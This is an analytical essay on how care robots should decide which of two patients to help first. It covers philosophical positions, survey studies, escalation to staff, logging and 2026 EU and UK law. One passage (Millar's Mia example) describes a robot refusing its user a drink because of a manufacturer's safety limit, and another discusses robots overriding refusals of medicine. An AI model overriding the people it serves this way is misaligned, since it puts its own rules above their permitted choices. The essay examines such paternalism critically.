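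The engineers wanted to help patients, but the design method went straight from describing the robot to evaluating it, with no step for writing and testing code. Landuyt calls this gap a "normative void" and argues that existing software's default settings fill it. In the project's inherited navigation code, keeping to one side when passing a person had a weight of −11.0 (the minus sign marks a reward), and progress towards the destination had a weight of 2.0. Landuyt concludes that the code gave politeness 5.5 times as much weight as efficiency. That follows only if the two quantities have comparable units, which is doubtful. Still, the weights were undocumented constants inside the program, where no nurse would have seen them.

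Landuyt compared this planner, which curves around people early, with a standard one that keeps to its line and reacts late. Each planner did better on one of two reasonable measures of considerate movement. The first was smoother, with a typical jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) of 3 to 4 m/s³ in the hallway scenarios, against 12 to 14 for the standard planner. However, it often came within 0.45 metres of people, while the standard planner generally kept further away in the busy hallway. A designer's choice of planner could therefore depend on whether they encoded respect as smoothness or as distance.

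Landuyt showed the planners to 20 people, mostly staff, and they disagreed too. In everyday scenes, those from hospitals preferred the standard planner because it was predictable, while those from care homes preferred the yielding one because it seemed attentive. In an emergency scene, both groups preferred the yielding planner. The sample is too small to establish what people in hospitals generally want, but it casts doubt on using one setting in every building.

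A good reply to this argument is that a value judgement inside a program does little harm if people can see it and dispute it. Landuyt's thesis uses a hierarchy that turns values into norms, and norms into technical requirements. For example, the value of responsiveness leads to the norm that a robot's movement should show what it will do next, which leads to the requirement that its planner signal which side it will pass on. A nurse can check the values and an engineer can check the technical requirements. The steps between them are still easy to get wrong, since one table in the thesis recommends a small safety margin around people in hospitals and a large one in care homes, while a later summary recommends the reverse.

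A principle can also rule out some encodings without selecting one. "Respect autonomy" excludes treating a capable patient who has refused, but it doesn't settle whether the robot should wait 10 or 20 seconds for an answer. In the two-patient case, the choice of encoding hardly affects whom the robot helps first, because any sensible measure ranks the unconscious patient as more urgent. The choice matters much more for consent; TIAGo's rules blocked an emergency call because they encoded autonomy as assent.

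### Reasons that change sides

Particularists think morality does not depend on principles at all. The best known is the philosopher Jonathan Dancy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes two kinds of principle they reject. An absolute principle makes every act of a certain type wrong overall, like a hard constraint in a robot. A contributory principle makes a feature always count for or against an act, like a weight in a score.

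The main argument for particularism is holism about reasons, the view that a feature can count in favour of something in one case and against it in another. If an object looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe the object is blue. The appearance no longer supports the belief that the object is red at all, which is different from supporting it but being outweighed. Reasons for action can reverse in the same way. The fact that an act is illegal usually counts against it, but may count in favour of it for someone protesting against the law.

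A care robot would meet similar cases. If a patient stops complaining, that is usually a reason to hurry less, but if she is bleeding and getting drowsy, it is a reason to hurry more. A moral example is harder to agree on. Suppose a resident with dementia asks where her husband is, and he died years ago. If the truth would make her grieve as if for the first time, a particularist might say that honesty no longer counts in favour of telling her. A generalist, who thinks morality depends on principles, can reply that honesty still counts but her grief outweighs it. Both would probably change the subject gently, so her case cannot settle the dispute.

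Generalists can also write the exception into the principle, as in "killing is wrong except in self-defence", an example from Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*. Particularists answer that the features of the case still make the act right or wrong, not the amended principle. An engineer can accept that answer and keep the rule. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) separates principles that explain why acts are right from principles that guide people towards right acts. A robot needs only the second kind. The same entry adds that a guide for people can leave room for judgement and need not be an algorithm. But a hand-written rule in a robot has to be an algorithm, and its author may not have thought of every exception.

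Holism is only the claim that any reason could count differently in some possible case, so some reasons could still count the same way in every case that actually occurs. A robot with a few tasks in one building may never encounter the exceptions. In *Particular Reasons*, Berker (2007) raises a deeper objection to particularists, who claim that no finite statement captures either when a feature is a reason or how reasons combine into a verdict. If both claims are true, Berker argues, it is unclear what it means to call something a reason for an act.

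Even if particularism is true, it is mainly an argument against hand-written rules. The encyclopedia's entry on particularism compares moral skill to knowing how to use the word "and", which people can do without a definition that covers all its uses. Language models have learned to use "and" in much the same way, so a particularist has some reason to prefer a model to a list of rules. However, nobody can check a model's moral judgement in advance as they can check a list.

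Few reasons favour treatment for one patient but not for the other. The main one is danger to life, which stops counting in favour of treatment if the patient has validly refused it. The rules already make an exception for valid refusal.

### Values without a common scale, and what a choice leaves behind

A weighted score assumes that one scale can measure everything that matters. Suppose a resident who often falls has to choose between freedom at home and safety on a ward, and neither seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better lunch on the ward would settle the choice, but for most people it would not. A single score cannot represent this, because if the two options have equal scores, any improvement to the ward gives it the higher one. Philosophers often call such values incommensurable.

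A program can instead compare the options on each value separately, discard any option that is worse than another on every value, and leave the choice among the rest to the resident. Some choices are also easy without an exact exchange rate between values. A nurse doesn't hesitate between preventing a minute of discomfort and saving a life, even though nobody can say how many minutes of discomfort equal a life. The original two-patient case mostly avoids the problem because it compares one patient's survival with another's. It would be harder if the first patient might lose a leg and the second would spend an hour in agony.

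Even a justified choice may wrong someone. The philosopher Bernard Williams thought ethical life was too untidy for any systematic moral theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* (2006). He argued that people's regret after a hard choice shows that the obligation they failed to meet was still binding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* gives the example of Sophie, whose two children will both be killed by a guard unless she chooses one to live. She has an equally strong reason to save each. A robot choosing between two equally urgent patients would be in a similar position. It could draw lots, which is fair, but a program that returned only "patient A first" would not record that the robot also had a duty to patient B.

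In *I dilemmi morali e il significato del rincrescimento*, Ostinelli (2009) replies that regret alone does not prove that such a dilemma is genuine. People can regret a loss without having done anything wrong. In *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, Cholbi (2016) proposes treating the denial of genuine dilemmas as an ideal that guides moral thinking. A designer could adopt this as a working assumption that every apparent dilemma has a solution, and program the robot to keep looking for another option, such as asking a visitor to press on one of the wounds.

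Whoever is right about regret, a designer can make the robot record who had to wait, for how long and what it promised them, then go back, explain the delay and tell the staff. Ross's list of duties already includes making amends, so a system based on duties can include this. The robot still feels no regret, and if patient B dies, the family will probably want somebody to be sorry. In the original case, the man waited only a few minutes for help he had no right to receive first, so an explanation is probably enough.

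### Care as a relationship

Care ethicists object that a general rule leaves out the relationship between the carer and the person. *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability* (Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues, 2021) describes Joan Tronto's account of care, which much of this work relies on. In her account, caring begins with noticing a need and taking responsibility for it. The carer then does the work and watches how the person responds, because only the response shows whether the care met the need. The ethicist Aimee van Wynsberghe applied this account to care robots and created the design method that Landuyt tested.

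Two residents may refuse breakfast in the same words, but a nurse who knows them understands that one is not hungry and the other wants company. A rule about refusals would treat them alike. Respess (2026), in *Care Norms and Carebots*, argues that the norms of good care emerge from particular relationships, as the carer asks, connects with the person and responds. A carebot may display sympathy, but it does not share the vulnerability that lets one person relate to another's situation, and it has little ability to improvise as a relationship changes. Respess accepts that continued physical experience might improve a robot's care, but doubts that it would be enough for the robot to care well.

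Tamir reports the philosopher Shannon Vallor's argument that robots could deprive human caregivers of goods central to their work, such as reciprocity and empathy. Vallor also worries that people's moral skills will weaken if machines do the moral work. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, accept this as a reason for caution, especially in care, but not as a reason never to build such machines. How much practice carers lose depends on how much of their work moves to the robot. A robot that gives first aid only when no nurse can come takes away little practice, while one that sits with residents every evening might take away a lot.

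Pirni and colleagues try to keep the relationship and add two general principles, autonomy and vulnerability. They call these principles "orientative", meaning that they guide a carer without fully determining what to do. This sensibly describes how good carers use principles, but Pirni and colleagues leave others to translate the principles into design requirements. An engineer would still not know what the robot should do when the two conflict, as they do when a confused woman is bleeding and tells the robot to go away.

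A better reply is that closeness is a poor guide when people compete for help. Pirni and colleagues imagine a fire in the home of a patient who has guests, and ask whom the care robot should save. They think it should not protect only its owner, although fewer people might then buy one. Similarly, suppose that of the two patients, the conscious man has talked with the robot every day for a year and the unconscious one is a visitor. An impartial rule would protect the visitor from losing out because of that relationship. The robot can still use what it knows about the man to decide how to explain the delay to him and to judge whether his shouting is normal for him or a sign of illness.

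### The case against artificial moral agents

Some critics think engineers should not try to encode moral principles at all. In *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018) use "artificial moral agent" for a robot that reasons about moral questions beyond safety without a human guiding it at the time. They argue a machine can work in a morally charged place without having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home needs training but no ethical theory. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, passes its findings to a human operator, who decides what to do.

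Van Wynsberghe and Robbins argue that machines that might hurt people need safety features, just as a lawn mower needs a guard over its blades. If a robot is too complex for its makers to predict, they argue, the makers should restrict where people use it. They also find it inconsistent to justify moral machines by saying both that robots are unpredictable and that moral reasoning will make the public trust them. They want a moratorium on the sale of robots claimed to have ethical reasoning skills.

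Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough in three kinds of situation: when doing nothing allows harm, when one person's safety competes with another's, and when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's right to refuse medicine. In these situations, a machine may need to make a moral judgement if it cannot leave it to a human, for example because there is no time. The two-patient case is of the first two kinds whenever staff cannot arrive soon enough, and also of the third if either patient has refused treatment. A robot that never bumped into anyone would meet every safety requirement even if it let the unconscious patient bleed to death.

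The critics could answer that nobody should leave a robot alone with patients who might need rescuing. That is reasonable in a hospital but harder to insist on in private homes. One family already leaves a man with dementia alone with a robot while they shop. If he collapses, the robot might call for help or might go on reminding him to drink, depending on what its designers did or failed to do. People who place a robot among patients have therefore already made a choice about emergencies, even if they wrote no rule for them.

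Even so, the robot itself may not have to reason about ethics. Formosa and Ryan use the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. A cash machine is an implicit agent because it pays out the correct amount without representing honesty. An explicit agent represents moral considerations and uses them to judge what to do. Formosa and Ryan think that weighing one person's safety against another's requires an explicit agent. But in the original two-patient case, people could do the weighing in advance and give the robot a short instruction to call staff and go to whoever does not respond. An explicit agent would be more useful in situations its designers had not considered.

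The proposed moratorium would not separate good robots from bad ones, because it applies to robots that *claim* ethical reasoning skills. A company could sell the same robot with the same rules and call it safe instead. The new label might stop some users from believing that the robot cares about them, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins rightly worry about, but it would not protect patients from a bad rule.

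### Bounded tasks and formal tests

A designer can take all these arguments seriously and still write rules for a narrow task. Formosa and Ryan point out that people need not agree about all of ethics, since healthcare already has broad, though not universal, agreement on principles. Rules for first aid to two adults in one care home have to cover far fewer situations than a complete moral theory. But the robot must also recognize situations its rules weren't written for, such as a fire in the room or a patient who is a child, and this is difficult because no list of them will be complete. When it recognizes one, it should call for help and take only actions it can undo.

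Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, propose a formal test for each rule. They treat a robot's rule as an action plan of the form "if these facts hold, do A". Applying ethical principles, written in logic, to the plan produces test propositions, which are statements about the world that can be true or false. The plan is ethical only if its test propositions are true, and machine learning can help check whether they are. Data about what people do or prefer are therefore used only to check whether a plan passes a test that philosophers have justified separately, never to decide what is right.

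One of their principles, generalisation, is roughly that a plan must still serve its purpose if everyone with the same reasons adopts it. Suppose the plan is "if a patient demands to go first, treat him first, because a demand is a sign of need". The test proposition might be "if every care robot did this, demands would still be a sign of need". That is probably false, because patients would learn to shout, so the plan fails. This reason for rejecting the plan does not depend on anyone's intuition about the shouting man.

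But the result depends on how the designer describes the plan. The rule "If a patient demands to go first and nobody else is in danger, treat him first" may pass, because demands would no longer get anyone ahead of a patient in danger. The designer still has to decide which description to test and what counts as danger, so the test reduces underdetermination but doesn't remove it.

### Uncertainty about the right theory

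A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is correct. One proposal is to treat this like uncertainty about facts, giving each theory a probability and choosing the option with the highest expected moral value. The earlier variant in which the man has an internal injury can be used to test this proposal. Going to him first gives 0.09 more expected survivors, but the worst-off-first rule favours the unconscious patient.

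Let c be the probability that worst-off first is the right principle, and x the moral value that this principle gives to going to the unconscious patient first, in the same units as survivors. The robot should then go to the unconscious patient if

cx > 0.09(1 − c)

If x is also 0.09, c has to be above 1/2. If x is 0.9, c only has to be above 1/11, and if x is 0.009, it has to be above 10/11. Nobody knows the right value of x, because worst-off first ranks the patients without measuring how much better one choice is than another. The theories therefore lack a common scale, as the values discussed earlier did.

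The designer could avoid x by following whichever theory seems most likely. But a theory with a probability of 51% would then always prevail over one with 49%, even if the choice were catastrophic under the second and made little difference under the first. The designer could also let a care home's staff and residents settle such cases in advance, but would then have to decide who should choose instead of which theory to follow.

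In the original two-patient case, the robot needs neither c nor x. All the principles that consider the patients' medical condition agree in this case, so the robot can act correctly without anyone knowing which principle is true.

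## Who sets the values, when a human takes over and who is responsible

Even when every ethical theory would have the robot go to the same patient, someone has to decide how long it waits for an answer, whom it tells about a refusal, and what it does when two patients are about equally urgent. A programmer or user sets the weights in the Agent-Deed-Consequence formula, and the two may want quite different things. The manufacturer, the hospital or care home, clinicians, the public and the patient all have some claim to make these choices.

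### Candidates for setting the values

The manufacturer sets the values by default, because a robot has to leave the factory with some settings. Millar (2016), in *An Ethics Evaluation Tool for Automating Ethical Decision-Making in Robots*, imagines Mia, a 43-year-old alcoholic who broke her pelvis and arm in a fall. She can leave hospital early because a care robot will fetch things for her at home. When she asks for another drink, the robot refuses because she has passed the limit in its safety profile. The designer may have set that limit only to avoid liability, but it lets someone Mia has never met restrict what she drinks in her own home, where before her fall she could have poured the drink herself. Millar calls this paternalism and compares it to the way doctors used to make end-of-life decisions for their patients.

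Millar accepts some defaults. A patient who consents to a course of treatment lets the nurse choose the details within the standard of care, and a manufacturer could similarly choose how firmly the robot presses on a wound. Millar cites a poll about a self-driving car that must sacrifice either its passenger or a child, in which 77% of participants said engineers had no moral authority to decide. They split almost evenly over whether the user or policymakers should decide.

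A hospital or care home knows its own patients better than a manufacturer does. In *More Process, Less Principles*, Palmer and Schwan (2023) propose that a home considering carebots set up a committee of nurses, doctors, administrators, carers, and current or former patients. The committee collects concerns through interviews and surveys, identifies the values behind them, ranks those values, and writes a policy, which it keeps checking against what happens. For instance, if a nurse fears losing time with residents, the value behind that concern is caring, and the home may find other ways to protect it.

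Clinicians and administrators have the final say in this scheme because they are legally and morally responsible for the results. That is reasonable, but they also pay for the staff, so in a home that is short of nurses at night, they might prefer a robot that calls nurses less often. The patients on the committee could not overrule them. Residents with advanced dementia, who may depend on the robot most, would be the hardest to include.

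Clinicians are the right people to judge how fast a bleeding patient will deteriorate, but that doesn't make them authorities on how much a refusal should count. The physicians who answered the forced-choice dilemmas often disagreed with one another. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn supports her doubts about ethics experts by citing the philosopher John Rawls's reasons why careful people disagree, such as vague moral concepts and different life experience. She does not think public opinion solves the problem when a decision mainly affects one person, because the paternalism would then come from both the experts and the majority.

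The public has a better claim to decide which patient a care robot helps first. Such a rule allocates help that both patients need, and anyone might one day be either of them.

### The robot as a moral avatar

Misselhorn would give most of the choices to the user. She calls a robot that has learned its user's value profile a "moral avatar", an extension of the user's moral character. Designers fix the list of values in advance, based on Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen's capability approach. This approach focuses on what people need to flourish, such as bodily health and the chance to form their own idea of a good life. The user then ranks the values. One person might keep the robot off the internet for privacy, while another who fears a stroke might want constant monitoring. The user can override the robot at any time.

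Critics could say that people who delegate moral decisions to a machine give up some of their autonomy. Misselhorn replies that the avatar decides only when its user can't, for instance when she is about to forget her medicine, and that working through the scenarios exercises the user's moral judgement. Some care ethicists object to making autonomy the main value, because people who need care depend on others. Misselhorn thinks that dismissing these people's wish for independence would itself be patronising.

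Misselhorn intends the proposal for people who are physically frail but can still make fundamental decisions about their lives, which leaves out many people with dementia. It is also of limited use once the user is unconscious, because the avatar would then be predicting what the user would have wanted, with the same accuracy problems as any other patient preference predictor.

A patient's own settings also cannot settle a conflict with another patient. In the earlier figures, waiting lowers the unconscious patient's chance of survival by 0.30 and the conscious man's by 0.01. Suppose the man's profile counts his own survival 100 times as much as a stranger's, while the unconscious patient's profile counts everyone equally. The case for each patient going first, by their own profile, is then

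conscious man: 100 × 0.01 − 0.30 = 0.70

unconscious patient: 0.30 − 0.01 = 0.29

If the robot compares these numbers, the man goes first because he is more selfish. The designer could prevent this by making the weights in each profile add up to 1. That changes the figures to about 0.007 and 0.145 and puts the unconscious patient first. But then the designer's rule for combining the profiles determines who goes first, and neither patient chose that rule.

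Misselhorn mentions that responsibility for several people might be a reason to give each person their own robot. Two robots can still need the same nurse, and if the unconscious woman's robot is charging, the man's robot has to choose whether to leave him to help her. A patient can give up his own claim to help by saying "help her first", but he cannot cancel another patient's claim, so he should be able to override the robot only on what happens to him.

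A reasonable division of the settings would be:

| Setting | Who should decide |
|---|---|
| Whether a valid refusal binds the robot | The law, with no local exceptions |
| The order of help | A public rule or, if there is none, a published policy that residents helped to write |
| How fast each condition worsens | Clinicians |
| Limits on force and speed | The manufacturer, within safety rules |
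| How often the robot checks on a patient, and whether it films in their room | That patient |

### What people think a carer should do

Soares, Piçarra and colleagues (2023), in *Ethics 4.0*, asked 524 people, mostly from Brazil and Portugal, to judge a carer called Lena. Lena is a nurse in some versions and a nursing robot in others. Her patient, who has no cognitive problems, refuses a medicine because it is unpleasant. Lena explains either the benefits of taking it or the harm of not taking it. She then either accepts the refusal or says the patient will have to take it. Each participant read one version and gave ratings from 1 to 7.

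| Average rating | Accepts the refusal | Overrides it |
|---|---|---|
| Morally acceptable | 5.16 | 4.54 |
| Warm | 4.88 | 3.39 |
| Competent | 4.83 | 5.14 |
| Trustworthy | 5.11 | 5.37 |

The difference in warmth is large, but the differences in competence and trust are small. Overriding the refusal raised trust only when Lena had talked about the benefits. People found the robot's behaviour about as acceptable as the nurse's. This may be because Lena never uses force. Soares and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people judged robots more harshly than humans for forcibly medicating a patient.

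Another team played the part of robot developers and used a survey to choose rules for a patient, Annie, who refuses her medicine. The 223 respondents, all in the United States, saw eight illnesses she might develop as a result, from mild vision impairment to acute schizophrenia. For each illness, they marked which of 12 responses the robot could permissibly make. More than 75% agreed on about half of the pairs of illness and response. The team concluded that the robot should always repeat its request and never restrain Annie. They also concluded that it should record her decision and tell her doctor or someone she trusts if the illness is severe, and should not restrict her freedom if the illness is less severe. Respondents disagreed about how much the robot could compromise her privacy in milder cases.

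The rule "always repeat the request" does not limit how often a robot may ask, and a robot that asked forty times would be harassing the patient. The respondents did not think that repeating a request violated autonomy, but MedEthEx scores trying again as a minor violation.

In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts about deceiving someone who is frustrated. In one scenario an older adult is learning to sort pills, and in the other a child is losing at Connect Four. The lay people gave their own views, while the experts answered on behalf of five ethical theories. When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, the lay people were clearly less willing to allow deception about the pills than about the game, and so were the experts under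 four of the theories. After a single mistake, only the ethics of care showed a clear difference. Respondents were probably stricter about the pills because a sorting error can kill, but the scenarios also differ in the person's age, so the survey cannot separate the effects of age and danger.

Carers' views matter because carers would work beside the robots. Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, showed 298 carers from the United States, Mexico and Chile videos of four kinds of robot. None of the videos showed a robot choosing between patients. The robots' average overall ratings were between 5.5 and 6.6 out of 7. Robots that help people walk scored highest, and robots that lift patients into bed scored lowest among the American carers. The Mexican and Chilean carers liked the robots at least as much as the Americans did but were less likely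 to expect to use them. In written answers, carers from all three countries wanted staff to be able to intervene and to keep responsibility for decisions about patients' health. Many were sceptical of using robots in psychiatric and children's wards, where patients may not understand what the machine is.

### Why approval does not justify a rule

Based on Soares and colleagues' results, a designer who wants the most acceptable robot would have it accept the refusal, but one who wants the most trusted robot might have it insist. Building a robot from such ratings is difficult partly because they cannot determine whether acceptability or trust matters more.

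Survey respondents are also rarely the people affected. The median age in the survey about Annie was 34 and the oldest respondent was 67, so few of them can have depended on a carer every day. Even a representative sample could approve of something that wrongs a patient. If 90% of people thought a robot should make a woman with the mental capacity to decide take her insulin, she would still have the right to refuse it under English law, and that right would protect her little if it depended on most people agreeing with her.

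Approval is better evidence on other questions. It can help a designer predict whether people will switch a robot off or stop confiding in it. It can also help a care home choose between defensible rules, such as whether the robot asks again after ten minutes or after thirty. Surveys about a specific robot in a specific building would probably be more useful than those about Lena or Annie, because respondents would have to imagine fewer details.

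### Handing over to a human

A robot should escalate, or pass the matter to a human, when someone may be in danger, when a decision may be outside its authority, or when it may be failing. Decisions outside its authority include whether to hold a confused patient's arm still and whether a letter refusing treatment is valid. Failures include a blocked camera and rules that leave the robot no permitted action.

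Misselhorn wants the robot to monitor itself, report faults to its user, and turn itself off if it becomes unsafe. Turning off is right for a robot whose arm moves unpredictably, but it could be the most dangerous response for a robot that is pressing on a wound. The designer therefore has to specify a safe state for each task. For pressing on a wound, that might mean keeping the arm still and the pressure steady while the alarm sounds.

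The alert should contain what a nurse needs to act, for example: "Room 4. Person on floor, not responding, bleeding from left arm. Robot pressing on wound. Second patient awake, asking for help. Nurse needed now." If the robot needs a decision, the alert should also include the question, the time available and what the robot will do if it gets no answer.

While it waits, the robot continues any first aid it is allowed to give, talks to both patients and watches for changes. It also needs a plan for when nobody answers. The times below are only examples, and a home would have to test its own.

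| Time since the robot detected the emergency | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Call the nurse on duty and set off towards the patient |
| 20 seconds without an answer | Call all staff in the building and sound an alarm |
| 60 seconds without an answer | Call the emergency services and keep the line open |
| After that | Continue permitted first aid and repeat the calls |

Calling people one after another would be much slower. If the robot cannot give the needed help and the patient's chance of survival falls by 0.03 a minute, trying three nurses in turn for two minutes each lowers that chance by 0.18, compared with 0.01 for waiting 20 seconds and then calling everyone.

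If the robot's task ended when a nurse tapped "accept", the patient would be left unattended until the nurse arrived. She may still be three minutes away, or another patient may delay her. The robot should therefore keep pressing on the wound until she has her own hand on the dressing and tells it to let go, and it should start calling again if she does not arrive when expected.

The robot should not gain new powers when staff don't answer it. If it may not use force or give medicines when a nurse is in the building, it should not be allowed to do so because she failed to answer, since she might have said no. This limit can lead to deaths, as the ban on force can, so clinicians should decide beforehand what the robot does if a foreseeable question goes unanswered.

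The robot also has to keep a log that lets someone reconstruct the decision afterwards. It should record:

- what the sensors detected about each patient, when, and with what certainty
- each patient's consent state and the evidence for it
- the options the robot considered, the rule that selected one, and who approved that version of the rules
- every call, who received it, who accepted it and when they arrived
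- any instruction from a human, and from whom
- what the robot did, who had to wait, and what it promised them

If a language model interpreted the scene, the log should also contain the model's original inputs and output, not just its later explanation. The log contains intimate information, so a home should restrict who can read it and delete routine entries after a fixed period.

### Alarm fatigue and over-reliance

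False alarms make staff slower to respond, an effect known as alarm fatigue. The home fall detector described earlier raised 0.65 false alarms per person per day. In a care home with 40 residents, that rate would produce 26 a day, or one about every 55 minutes. If each took three minutes to check, staff would spend 78 minutes a day on them. The home should have the robot ask the resident first, and should also track how many alerts turn out to be real.

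Staff can also make the opposite mistake of relying on the robot too much, assuming that everyone is well because it hasn't alerted them. Some carers in the study by Londoño and colleagues feared that co-workers would miss signs that call for human judgement, or that trainees would no longer learn to take vital signs. Another carer pointed out that someone has to watch a lifting robot the whole time, so it may save no work.

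Over-reliance on a robot can make a home less safe than it was without one. Suppose regular rounds find 60% of emergencies in time, and the robot independently detects 50%, which is more than most of the fall detectors managed with real falls. Together they miss 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20 and catch 80%. If staff stop doing rounds because they trust the robot, the home catches only 50%, fewer than with rounds alone.

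Staff should therefore continue their rounds until the home has good evidence about the emergencies the robot misses, as well as its false alarms. They can collect some of this evidence by recording every emergency they find before the robot does, and by occasionally staging a fall without warning the night shift.

### Who answers for a mistake

A robot cannot bear responsibility for what it does, according to Misselhorn, who counts such machines as moral agents only in the sense that they process moral information. The public may partly agree, since participants in the study by Soares and colleagues rated Lena's moral responsibility at 4.44 when she was a nurse and 3.30 when she was a robot. Soares and colleagues did not ask who should bear the remaining responsibility. Carers in the study by Londoño and colleagues wanted to know who would be responsible, and suggested the nurse, the hospital,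 the manufacturer and the programmer.

Suppose the unconscious patient dies because the robot went to the conscious man. The log may show that the robot recorded the patient as asleep, which suggests a fault in the manufacturer's detector or poor maintenance. It may show that the robot assessed the scene correctly but the home had set it to give more weight to complaints. Or the robot may have made the right choice and called a nurse who accepted the call but never came. More than one party can be at fault, and the home may share responsibility for the nurse's failure if it left her alone with sixty residents.

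Responsibility should depend on how much control each party had. It would be unfair to blame a nurse for approving a robot's plan if she had ten seconds to read it and was supervising nine other robots. Human oversight protects patients only if the person overseeing the robot has the time, information and authority to change its decision.

### The law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives the example of a system that prioritises patients in an emergency department, even if it makes no clinical assessment. A chatbot that triggers emergency medical services in a medical institution is also on the list, but a program that only transcribes emergency calls is not. Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026) says that makers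 of high-risk systems have duties on data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and registration. The Act also requires these systems to log events automatically and to let supervisors stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on the machine.

None of these duties applies yet. An amending regulation entered into force in July 2026, and Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as triage, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices. A triage system on the market before December 2027 comes under the rules only if someone substantially modifies it later, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private care home could therefore buy a triaging robot now and use it without these duties ever applying.

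Medical-device law already applies to a robot if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating an illness or injury. An independent body must assess all but the lowest-risk devices. Osborne Clarke explains that a triage tool that is also a medical device must satisfy both laws, and that having a clinician review its decisions does not take it out of the high-risk category.

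Product-liability law decides who pays when a defective product injures someone. The EU's new directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the manufacturer withholds evidence, which is another reason to keep a good log. It is less clear when a bad choice between patients counts as a defect. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, and a robot that left a bleeding patient for a shouting one would probably fail that test. In a close case, a court might find either choice acceptable. Claims against a careless nurse or care home fall under each country's own law, and the Commission dropped its proposal for separate AI liability rules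 in 2025.

A robot used in England falls outside the AI Act unless its maker also sells it in the EU. British medical-device rules and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 apply instead, and it is doubtful whether software on its own counts as a product under the 1987 Act.

Two standards deal with care robots more directly. ISO 13482:2014 sets safety requirements for personal care robots, including mobile servant robots that fetch things and machines that help people move. It covers hazards such as collisions and batteries, and excludes medical devices. BS 8611:2023 is a British guide to identifying ethical harms, such as deception, loss of privacy and over-dependence, and reducing their risk. It contains recommendations, not requirements. Neither standard specifies which of two patients a robot should help first.

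### A companion robot that sometimes triages

Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a system's intended use determines whether it is high-risk, however rare that use is. A companion robot that mostly talks to residents could therefore be high-risk if it is also intended to choose between patients, even if it rarely does so. According to Osborne Clarke, one module with a listed use makes the whole system high-risk. Foreseeable uses also count as intended unless the maker has clearly excluded them. The draft isn't binding, and its main triage example is an emergency department, so it is unclear how far the triage listing applies to care homes.

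| Rules | Robot that only keeps people company | Robot that also ranks patients and gives first aid |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, triage listing | Probably not covered | Probably covers the whole robot, from 2 December 2027 |
| Medical-device law | Not covered, unless the maker gives it a medical purpose | Probably covered |
| Product liability | Covered | Covered |
| ISO 13482 (2014) | Covered if it is a mobile servant or another listed type | Not covered if it is a medical device |
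| BS 8611:2023 | Voluntary guidance | Voluntary guidance |

A companion robot could also count as high-risk under the draft guidelines if it infers people's health from their gait and sorts them by stage of disease. A robot that follows residents along a corridor might easily do this.

A care home can also change the robot's legal position. It might add an instruction to the prompt of a companion robot that runs on a language model, such as "If two residents need help, go to the more urgent one first." According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, an organisation that repurposes an AI system for a listed use legally becomes its provider. If the listing covers care homes, the home would take on a manufacturer's duties from December 2027, probably without anyone there realising.
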